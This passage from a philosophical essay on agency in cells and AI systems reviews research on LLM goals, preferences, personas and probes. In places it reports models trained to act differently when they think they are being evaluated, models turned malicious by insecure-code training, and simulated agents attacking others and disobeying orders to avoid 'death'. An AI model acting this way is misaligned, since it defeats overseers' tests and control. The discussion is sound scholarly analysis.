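DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can test whether an organism acts "as a whole". Experimenters can change a cell's proteins or its temperature, but they can't change the whole cell without changing its parts. An engagement theorist can reply that the whole needn't be an additional cause. "The cell as a whole regulates its swimming" may mean only that the state of the cell's metabolism affects how it swims. The comparison of well-fed and starving cells would test this.

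Their objection to theories based on self-maintenance is different and harder to answer. They accept that cells maintain themselves through interdependent processes, but say that biologists can explain this without the concept of agency. If so, the engagement view might be true but make no difference to biology.

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, a manuscript on his website, Philip Ball agrees that the claims DiFrisco and Gawne criticise would need strong proof, but objects that they have chosen a broad target. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) defend some explanations in terms of goals. They say these explanations can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they also risk leaving things out. These are good reasons to keep talking about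 goals, and they are the kind Dennett gave, but they don't show that an organism has goals independently of how useful it is to say so.

### Agency as anticipation

López-Díaz and Gershenson respond to the charge of untestability by distinguishing four conditions that a system may meet and proposing ways to detect them.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue | Order that doesn't maintain its own constraints, such as a flame |
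| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | Pursuing a goal that someone else set, or just settling into equilibrium |
| Agency | Uses an internal structure to adjust its coupling in light of what may happen | Feedback whose variables someone else fixed, as in a thermostat |
| Open-endedness | Changes which possibilities matter to it | Adjusting its settings within a fixed set of possibilities |

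Anticipation in this sense means that traces of a system's past influence what it does before an event has fully happened. It doesn't require conscious foresight. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single large cell without a nervous system, seems to anticipate in this way. In an experiment published in 2008, Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed it to cooler, drier air at regular intervals, and it slowed down each time. After they stopped, it sometimes slowed down when the next exposure would have come.

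López-Díaz and Gershenson count anticipation as agency only if it comes from a structure that the system itself produces, maintains and revises. A heater that warms up before a cold night does not meet this condition if an engineer supplies its sensor, forecast and target temperature.

They propose testing for anticipation with a pair of quantities:

predictive gain = prediction error without the internal variables − prediction error with them

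intervention effect = loss of useful action after disrupting those variables

The predictive gain shows whether the internal variables help an observer predict the system's future viability better than its surroundings and immediate reactions alone would allow. The intervention effect shows whether the system actually uses these variables. The experimenter has to compare disrupting these variables with a disruption that does similar general damage, because an injured organism will do worse at almost everything. Both quantities must be above zero, because a variable might predict what happens without influencing it, and one that influences behaviour without predicting anything might just be part of ordinary feedback.

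In *Physarum*, the internal variables might be the rhythmic changes in calcium that help coordinate its movement. López-Díaz and Gershenson would expect disrupting these rhythms to impair the organism's adaptive behaviour even when signals from its surroundings are still available. If the disruption had no more effect than general damage, the claim that the rhythms provide anticipation would fail.

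Another measure, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns where the system's machinery comes from. López-Díaz and Gershenson use the word "interpreter" for a component that connects a signal to its effect, such as a receptor. Each interpreter has a weight that reflects how much it matters to viability:

index = weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains / weight of all its interpreters

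Suppose a bacterium depends on a receptor with weight 5, a signalling protein with weight 3 and a motor with weight 2. If the bacterium makes and maintains all three, the index is 10/10, or 1. If an experimenter has to keep supplying the receptors, the index falls to 5/10. A robot whose owner maintains all its parts has an index of 0, however well it works.

To calculate this index, someone has to decide which processes are inside the system, so the index still requires a frame. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept this and ask researchers to report how much their results change when they divide up the system differently.

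They also say which results would count against their proposal. A system they classify as strongly agentive might turn out only to adjust its settings, while the connections between its sensing and acting stay fixed. An experimenter or host might be supplying the interpreters that the system supposedly makes. Apparent changes in what matters to the system might not keep it viable, and would then look more like instability than open-endedness. The measures would be too permissive if they gave high agency scores to synthetic chemical compartments that merely grow and reproduce, and too weak if they couldn't distinguish regulators with fixed connections from groups of cells that reorganise themselves after a disturbance.

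Most of these results would refute a claim about a particular system or measure, but none would refute the definition of agency as anticipation, since someone could keep the definition and conclude that fewer systems meet it. Experiments rarely refute any theory's definitions, but they can show that a definition is useless, for example if the properties it groups together hardly ever occur together.

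López-Díaz and Gershenson have a good answer to the objection that claims about biological agency can't be tested, though they call their measures preliminary. Their answer to the objection that biologists don't need the concept is weaker. DiFrisco and Gawne could welcome an experiment on calcium in *Physarum* as ordinary research into mechanisms. To show that the concept contributes something, researchers would have to use it to predict a result they had no other reason to expect, such as that organisms that make their own sensors cope better with unfamiliar disturbances.

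## What the attribution view predicts about AI systems

On the attribution view, an AI system is an agent to the degree that describing it in terms of goals and beliefs predicts its behavior better than other descriptions do. For a language model, the obvious alternative is to describe it as producing whatever text usually comes next. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, both descriptions predict "Paris". Attributing a goal is more useful when an AI agent spends hours repairing a piece of software. An observer who assumes that the system wants the tests to pass can predict that it will try a different repair after one fails, without knowing what that repair will be.

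Agency should therefore come in degrees, and should usually be easier to detect in long tasks, where describing the system as pursuing a goal has more chances to do better than rival descriptions. On the ten-step path to a balloon, for example, the agent description moved ahead of the others only at the seventh step. A system's agency may also change with the prompt, because the same network might work steadily towards a goal under some instructions and drift from it under others.

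People who investigate AI agents already use this kind of description. In its August 2026 inquiry, METR, which evaluates AI systems, cited a motive to explain how OpenAI's agents behaved in one incident. But explaining behaviour afterwards is easier than predicting it, so experiments are a better test of the view.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave eight language models building tasks in a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height. Their score is

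goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

The researchers tested each ability separately to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. For example, they measured how accurately a model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the blocks that seemed tallest.

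Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model could average 17 if it made full use of its ability to measure them. Its towers average 16.5, which is 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres of improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

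Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the program replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Most models didn't make full use of their abilities on every task. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without measuring again. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even when encouraged, it did much worse than its abilities allowed.

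An observer who attributed the goal "build the tallest tower" would have expected more measuring. But "build a fairly tall tower without taking too long" might have predicted the behaviour well, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have given the models competing aims of this kind. A low score therefore counts against one goal, but another may still fit.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks and, with some exceptions, in a separate test where a tower kept falling down and the model could either rebuild it or give up. So someone who has watched a model on one task can predict something about how persistent it will be on another, as the attribution view leads us to expect. However, all the tasks took place in the same small simulated world. Everitt and colleagues used models available in early 2025 and left out those trained to reason at length, because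 those models often made up the world's replies. The scores may therefore not apply to current systems.

### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that language models had not been given in the prompt. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer from each pair they were shown. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

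If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits its choices. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce such a cycle in a quarter of groups of three options. The largest models did so in fewer than 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. On their model, the probability of choosing x over y is

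P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ converts any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for 0 and about 0.84 for 1. So if x's average utility is one unit higher than y's, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula uses only 1,000 numbers to describe the choices between all 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes. If it fits well, the choices contain a real pattern by Dennett's criterion. The fit improved as models became larger. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the probability-weighted average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

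Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their results show that the models' choices are orderly, but a model can rank outcomes without trying to bring any of them about. An observer could also predict part of the ranking by assuming that the model says what people usually say, since most people prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt.

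GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny having such preferences when asked directly. An observer who relied on its statements about its values would predict its choices badly. This supports using utilities fitted to its choices instead, provided that they still predict what it chooses when the same question comes up in a different setting.

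### The same choices in different settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this with 50 outcomes and five models. They presented the same choices on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings (1 would mean identical rankings). But 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly up or down between at least two settings.

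The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any setting was 2.47 times the lowest. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three settings.

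These changes weren't just noise. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, for example by which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests, compared with 3 of 30 for rewording the question and 8 of 150 for changing how randomly the model picked its words.

Some newer results suggest more stability. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products and found that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. This is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' results, because rewording a question leaves the task the same. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports mixed evidence from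 30 models choosing between short-term and long-term options in eight settings. Some models' preference for the long-term option varied by more than 20 percentage points between settings, while others' hardly varied.

An attribution theorist can accept that preferences depend on the setting, since people also say different things in a job interview and among friends. But a single goal, such as writing what suits the setting, might explain the changes better than a set of slightly different value systems. A system with that goal would have reason to choose differently in a school essay and a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. If the second explanation is right, the fitted utilities describe what the system writes, and may be weak evidence of what it would try to achieve with tools.

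The two studies' findings on capability also seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were more coherent, whereas Trhlik and colleagues found that the setting affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 most and the small Llama-3.1-8B least. Both findings could be right, because a more capable model may be more consistent within each setting and better at telling the settings apart.

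### Network, character or whole system

If the same network has different preferences in different settings, it isn't obvious what has the preferences. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor. The chatbot's network has learned from novels, interviews and many other texts, so it can continue a conversation as many different characters. The paper distinguishes these characters from the simulator, meaning the network together with the procedure that picks each next fragment of text.

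They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, it can answer each question in a way that fits its earlier answers without settling on an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot might say a violin. If the player then regenerates that reply, it might say a cello, as long as a cello also fits. During the game, an observer would therefore gain nothing by attributing the thought of a violin to the chatbot, but could predict that it would name something consistent with its answers.

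Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, though a character can appear to have them. They write that a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". They mainly discuss networks trained to predict text but not yet refined with rewards. They concede that the difference between acting for oneself and only playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot" if the system can send emails.

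An attribution theorist can explain why playing a character is usually different from having that character's goals. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to kill Duncan, because other goals, such as finishing the scene and going home, predict the actor's behaviour better. If a chatbot has no goals outside its role, the character's goals may be the best available description of what the system is trying to do.

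It would be different if the network had aims of its own and played the character only to achieve them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, leave open whether this is so. They propose that a network first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to people in a story, but more questionable to attribute them to the network.

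Researchers can also change which character appears without retraining the network. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to how closely it follows the Assistant role. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was playing an engineer and said it was both a language model and an engineer. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it denied being a language model. An observer who attributed to the network a single belief about what it is would mispredict one of these answers.

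In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues instead that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. On his account, two people who use the same chatbot at the same moment are talking to different quasi-agents. This fits how chatbots behave, since what one user says affects later replies in that conversation but usually not in anyone else's.

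For AI agents, memory and tools matter too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an AI agent's behaviour as the joint result of its network and everything around it, including prompts and control rules. Suppose a system playing twenty questions writes "violin" in a private file and consults the file before each answer. An observer can predict that it will name a violin, however often the player asks. With the file, the whole system has settled on an object, which the unchanged network didn't do alone. Similarly, a record of failed repairs may explain why a coding agent doesn't retry them.

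The attribution view can therefore identify different agents for different behaviour. An observer may best predict a chatbot's tone and opinions by treating the character as the agent, and the course of a long repair by treating the whole system as the agent. This seems acceptable, since observers can also predict a company's decisions without treating each employee as having the company's goals. But a user who sees only the output may predict it equally well whichever candidate she treats as the agent. Peacocke's example of the remote-controlled body raised the same problem. To solve it, an observer has to find out which parts of the system affect the behaviour.

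### Whether an attribution works in new situations

The goal an observer attributes to a system can fit everything the observer has seen and still fail to predict what the system does elsewhere. For example, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through mazes represented as text. In some mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, so it seemed to collect the key only to get through the door.

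Arghal and colleagues then removed the door. The model still collected the key, now useless, in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, where one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model collected it in 67 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. An observer who watched the model only in mazes where it needed the key could not have found this attraction.

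A system may even behave differently because someone is testing it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are optional labels in computer code, only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, or when it could work that out. Someone who studied it only in obvious tests would mispredict its ordinary behaviour, and further tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the mistake.

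Models that give similar answers can also differ in how easily they change them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that ended up with similar preferences after different sequences of training. Researchers tried to change the models' answers, for example by telling them to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposite side's answer. How often the models switched depended largely on the preferences they had acquired in the first stage of this training. A questionnaire at the end of training would not have revealed this difference.

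An attribution theorist can reply that every description based on past behaviour faces this problem, including "it produces the text that usually comes next". The attribution also held under some changes of situation. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated their mazes and swapped the start with the goal, and none of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. The mazes without a door led to a better attribution, that the model wants to reach the goal but keys distract it. This attribution correctly predicts the model's bias in the maze with two routes.

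Attributing a character to a system may predict behaviour that a narrower description misses. Marks and colleagues discuss models that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. These models also began to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations, which we would expect if they were playing someone malicious but not if we knew only that they wrote insecure code. The wider change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which is consistent with the attribution because someone who writes such code on request need not be malicious. However, Marks and colleagues present their account partly as an explanation of results that were already known, and they are unsure how completely it explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

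The reply shows that the objection applies to more than goals, but the problem is worse for AI systems than for people. We have reason to expect other people to behave as we would in unfamiliar situations, since they have similar bodies and needs and grew up among other people. Training on human text gives some reason to expect a chatbot's character to resemble a person's, but it is weaker evidence about what a system has learned from automatic rewards. An attribution theorist should therefore treat success in one kind of situation as evidence of agency there, and test the attribution again when the situation changes significantly.

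### Evidence from inside the network

When several goals or beliefs fit the same behaviour, a researcher may be able to choose between them by examining the network. Xu and Rivera made an early attempt at this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). They reasoned that a system has to plan further ahead if it is rewarded rarely than if it is rewarded at every step. They tried to create a similar contrast by training copies of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. The training procedure scored some copies on their prediction of every fragment of text and others on only one or ten random fragments.

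Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activity. If the classifier gives a probability p that a copy had the rarer scores, their measure of goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a measure of 4. The classifier also worked on copies trained on a different set of problems. When trained on copies with either one or all of the fragments scored, it placed copies with ten scored fragments between those two groups.

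This shows that the training left a recognisable trace in the network, but it probably doesn't show that the trace had anything to do with goals. A model scored on a single random fragment only has to predict that fragment, which doesn't require planning for a distant reward. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

Later studies looked for more specific states. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that estimate some quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could estimate an outcome's utility from the activity its description produced, and were more accurate in larger models. The network therefore contains information about the ranking, but a probe may pick up information that the network doesn't use.

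Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct a map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's activity just before it began to reason about its next move. About 70 per cent of the map's cells were correct. It showed roughly where the model and the goal were, but was much less accurate about walls. The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the real maze and on the reconstructed one.

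| Size of maze | Moves that were best on the real maze | Moves that were best on the reconstructed maze | Wrong moves that were best on the reconstructed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from a wrong idea of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal, two explanations that behaviour alone often can't distinguish. This evidence is only suggestive, because some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map. On average across the five sizes, 86.9 per cent of the moves fitted the real maze and 82.5 per cent fitted the reconstructed one. An observer who ignored the probe and assumed that the model saw the maze correctly would therefore have predicted more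 of its moves. The reconstruction did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

Another probe tested for plans. The probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted the next five moves exactly in 7.3 per cent of cases from the activity before reasoning, which is far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance but too low to be of much practical use.

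Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by altering its activity. Altering one layer at a time, at the points where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either where the network processed the maze or just before it produced a move. The map may therefore reflect what the model has taken in without guiding its moves.

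The evidence for character traits is stronger, because researchers have changed behaviour by changing the corresponding network activity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control such traits. Marks and colleagues report that one such pattern occurs when a network processes text in which people flatter others. Adding the pattern to the network's activity during a conversation makes the Assistant more flattering.

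How much internal evidence matters depends on the version of the attribution view. Dennett doesn't require beliefs to be separate items inside a system, so for him a failed search for a map wouldn't show that the model has no beliefs about the maze. A successful search could still help an observer decide which beliefs to attribute and whether to expect the same behaviour in a new maze. Internal evidence matters more to someone who accepts Block's objection and requires the right sort of process to produce the behaviour. Finding a map with a probe wouldn't satisfy that person unless researchers also showed that changing the map changes where the model goes.

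## What the engagement view predicts about AI systems

Engagement theorists decide whether an AI system is an agent by asking whether it keeps itself going (individuality), whether anything is good or bad for it (normativity), and whether it regulates its own dealings with its surroundings (interactional asymmetry). They don't decide by how well its goals predict its behaviour, or by whether a probe can find those goals inside the network. Xabier Barandiaran, who had co-written the 2009 definition, and Almendros applied these conditions to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They concluded that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third.

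### The three conditions applied to a chatbot

It is hard even to say which part of a chatbot system should meet the individuality condition. The text in the chatbot's input changes constantly but does nothing by itself. The network is a fixed set of operations that transform this text. The hardware works the same way whatever program it is running. None of these produces or repairs itself, and engineers maintain the network and the hardware. Barandiaran and Almendros add that producing a reply doesn't change a language model's network. The network also doesn't need to run in order to persist, unlike a bacterium, which falls apart when it stops working.

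A chatbot fails the normativity condition because nothing it does puts it at risk, and because its developers chose the measure of error that shaped it in training. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured". For example, a chatbot's recipe lists steps in an order that leads to a cake because the people who wrote the recipes in its training text wanted cakes. They also point out that a chatbot often fails to notice a mistake until a user asks it to check, and can then identify the mistake correctly, which they take as a sign that it has no purposes of its own. People also overlook mistakes until someone asks, so this sign is weaker than the argument from risk, which would stand even if chatbots caught all their own errors.

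It is less clear whether a chatbot meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to something that a prompt pushes downhill, along a path that is fixed apart from some randomness. But each fragment of text the chatbot produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it partly changes its own path. Needing a push shouldn't count against it, because a person who answers a question also responds to a prompt. The more serious problem is that regulation, as Barandiaran and colleagues define it, has to serve a norm, and the chatbot has no norm of its own.

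### What memory, tools and long tasks change

Barandiaran and Almendros also discuss the additions that turn a language model into an AI agent, such as stored notes, written plans and tools. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to pursue his aims. The notes let him carry out long plans, but they aren't the source of needs such as hunger, which he would have without them.

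The additions affect asymmetry most. An AI agent repairing software chooses which files to open, and therefore what it reads next. It can also write a script that runs the tests after every change and reports only the failures, which changes how its surroundings affect it from then on. This is modulation in the sense of the 2009 definition. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such additions shift the asymmetry towards the model. "Reactive" is no longer a good description of what happens between the first instruction and the final result when an agent works alone for hours.

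Memory also partly answers the objection about individuality, because a record of failed repairs affects what the agent tries next. But the agent still does little to maintain itself. The Semantic Closure Index, which López-Díaz and Gershenson proposed for living systems, gives a rough idea of how little. An AI agent might depend on its network with weight 6, on the program that runs it with weight 3, and on a script that it wrote and maintains with weight 1. Its index would then be 1/10, compared with 1 for a bacterium that makes all its own working parts. These weights are invented, but any reasonable choice would give most of the weight to parts that people maintain.

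An AI agent that earned money and paid for its own computers would be a harder case, like Dennett's imaginary thermostat that buys its own fuel. If it earned too little, it would stop running, so its activity would help to keep it going. It would still depend on people to make its chips, but animals also depend on things they can't make. An engagement theorist could reply that an agent that ran out of money wouldn't decay, since someone could restart it from its files years later. That seems right about the files, but less clearly so about the agent's activity, which would have ended.

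The verdict on normativity holds up best. Today's AI agents respond to failed tests without a user pointing them out, so the sign that Barandiaran and Almendros relied on has largely disappeared. But the failure is bad by the user's standard, and the agent is no worse off if the user cancels the job halfway through.

### Stricter and looser requirements

*Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Johannes Jaeger, 2024) sets a strict condition for a system to have its own goals. Jaeger argues that organisms can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas people give a program both its target and the environment it runs in. He adds that a program works on problems someone has already defined, while an organism has to work out what its problems are. This contrast is hard to maintain for AI agents. A user who complains that a website is slow hasn't defined the problem,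 and the agent may have to discover that the cause is a badly organised database. Jaeger's case therefore rests mainly on self-manufacture, which more memory or skill can't replace.

Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict. They think genuine digital agency might still be possible, though it would depend on how the processes were organised and not just on how many there were.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, argue that using language requires a body, participation with others, and precariousness, and that language models lack all three. They see speaking as a way of managing tensions in a shared activity. At a job interview, for example, the setting already constrains what both people can do, and each remark settles one difficulty while creating others. They reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing that engineers can capture in data. By their standard,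 playing with a baby who can't yet talk is closer to minimal language use than producing grammatical sentences without a body.

If the engagement view is right, a chatbot doesn't take part in language as people do. This doesn't mean that no AI system is an agent, because bacteria are agents on this view even though they have no language. The argument counts most against inferring agency from fluent conversation.

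Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency that doesn't require life. An agent's actions and goals must depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible actions, and what it has learned as an individual. Its actions must also change these, and it must develop new goals while pursuing its original ones. For instance, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to open everything else it finds.

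Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time did not meet their threshold for agency, because people still prescribed what the models should learn and do. But they thought that characters in a simulated town, built by Park and colleagues in 2023, did meet it inside the simulation. Each character stored its experiences and used them to make plans, though some retrieved the wrong memories or invented events. They also discussed Coscientist, a system that searched the web for the best conditions for a chemical reaction and then produced the reaction in a real laboratory. They considered it more of a tool, but suggested that combining its abilities with the characters' memories might produce an agent. An AI agent with lasting memory and real tools roughly matches this combination. If its experiences lead it to new goals, it may already meet their threshold, which they say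 a bacterium does not meet.

Patrick Butlin's *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) sets a less demanding standard, arguing that systems that learn from reward by interacting with an environment satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. This would seem to exclude a network trained only to predict text, whose guesses don't affect what it reads next, and to include one trained by trial and error to repair software. Since a network usually stops learning once it is trained, one would have to say either that only the training process is an agent or that the network keeps the goals it acquired in training. The second option seems reasonable, because people also act on habits they no longer revise. But Barandiaran and colleagues would object that the reward was never good for the system.

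### AI agents without a task

If an agent needs goals of its own, one might look at what AI agents do when nobody gives them any. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each. In each run, a program restarted the model for ten cycles and included the model's earlier output in its input. The model could store notes and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply. Its instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want."

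In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set up a project and worked on it. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 produced each pattern once.

One o3 agent started from the way ant colonies find short routes by following scent trails. It devised an algorithm with a "negative pheromone" to mark routes to avoid, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. Nobody had asked it to do this, which is evidence against the claim that such systems notice mistakes only when prompted. The agent also seems to have developed new goals, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require.

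However, the instructions in effect gave the model the task of exploring. They described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The program also kept restarting it, and without this every run would have ended with the first response. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and design. The runs show that an AI agent can choose a specific project without a user and that the choice depends heavily on the model, but they don't show that anything about the project matters to the agent.

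No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond the session. An engagement theorist would expect this of a system with nothing to lose, but it is weak evidence because nothing threatened these agents, the general instructions didn't mention that the run would end, and the agents could have done little about it except message the operator.

### Simulated hunger and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they used up energy and died when it reached zero. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody had programmed them to try to survive. When food was extremely scarce, attack rates rose above 80 per cent in the strongest models. In another test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure, and the proportion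 that complied fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the route led through deadly poison.

An attribution theorist can explain this by saying that the agents wanted to live, which predicts when they will disobey. An engagement theorist will look at how dying affects the system. A cell works less and less well as it runs short of energy, because its pumps and enzymes need it. A language model can choose a move just as well with one unit of simulated energy left as with a hundred, and the network is unchanged after the character dies. The agents may have avoided death because characters in their training text usually do. Researchers could test this by keeping the rules but describing low energy and death in neutral terms, such as a counter reaching zero and a player leaving. If the agents then stopped avoiding that outcome, they would have been responding to the wording rather than the loss.

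Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, tried to build a system whose words have consequences for its own future. They call it an "embodied mortal agent", although its body is simulated. It only chooses between four actions, and a program supplies fixed wording, so it isn't a chatbot. It starts with 350 points of health, which can fall but never rise, and its life ends for good when they run out.

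In each encounter, a simulated partner makes a request, phrased either politely or in a businesslike way. The system can refuse in silence, refuse but appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Its surroundings cost it about four points of health per encounter, unless the partner protects it. Appealing without answering costs 0.25 points and answering costs 1.75. If p is the probability of protection, the expected losses at full health are roughly

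silence: 4

refusing and appealing: 0.25 + 4(1 − p)

answering: 1.75 + 4(1 − p)

Answering is therefore better than silence only if p is above 1.75/4, or about 0.44. The system has to learn from experience how p depends on the request, the partner and its own choice of words. The same damage harms it more as its health declines.

Chen and Chen paired one group of systems with partners who tended to protect a system if it answered polite requests with an appeal and businesslike requests with an offer of exchange. Another group had partners with the opposite tendency. After 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite responses and applied them to new requests. In the main experiment, with 200 systems, the right kind of answer raised the probability of protection by 34 percentage points over the wrong kind. Systems lasted about 1.4 encounters (5 per cent) longer when they used what they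 had learned about phrasing and partners than when they ignored these differences. A second set of 200 systems gave similar results.

In a further comparison, a program restored the system's health after every encounter. The right answer still protected the system's health during the encounter, but the reset guaranteed that it made no difference to health at the start of the next one. The result therefore confirms that the simulation works as designed, but it is little evidence of whether precariousness creates norms, although Chen and Chen take it to isolate the contribution of precariousness.

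The systems in this comparison pursued an external score instead of longer survival, and still responded to their partners in the ways they had learned. The designers could replace survival with a score and leave the learning in place, which suggests that survival was also a target they had supplied. Chen and Chen acknowledge that norms generated by a system's own organisation would be a stronger achievement and don't claim to have produced them.

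They do claim linguistic agency for their system, by turning Birhane and McGann's three requirements into checks that a simulated body can pass. Masumori and Ikegami's agents also pass these checks. An ordinary personal assistant with lasting memory doesn't, because it participates in language but has no body and nothing at risk. Someone who requires a living body will reject the checks, and the better reason for doing so is that these systems' needs are separate from whatever keeps them working. It isn't enough to object that a designer set the needs, since a cell designed in a laboratory could really starve.

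### A person and a chatbot together

Barandiaran and Almendros consider language models more than text predictors. They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which lets people converse with a vast body of human writing. They also argue that a person and a model together can produce a new form of agency, which they call "midtended" because it falls between an intention inside someone's head and the use of an external tool.

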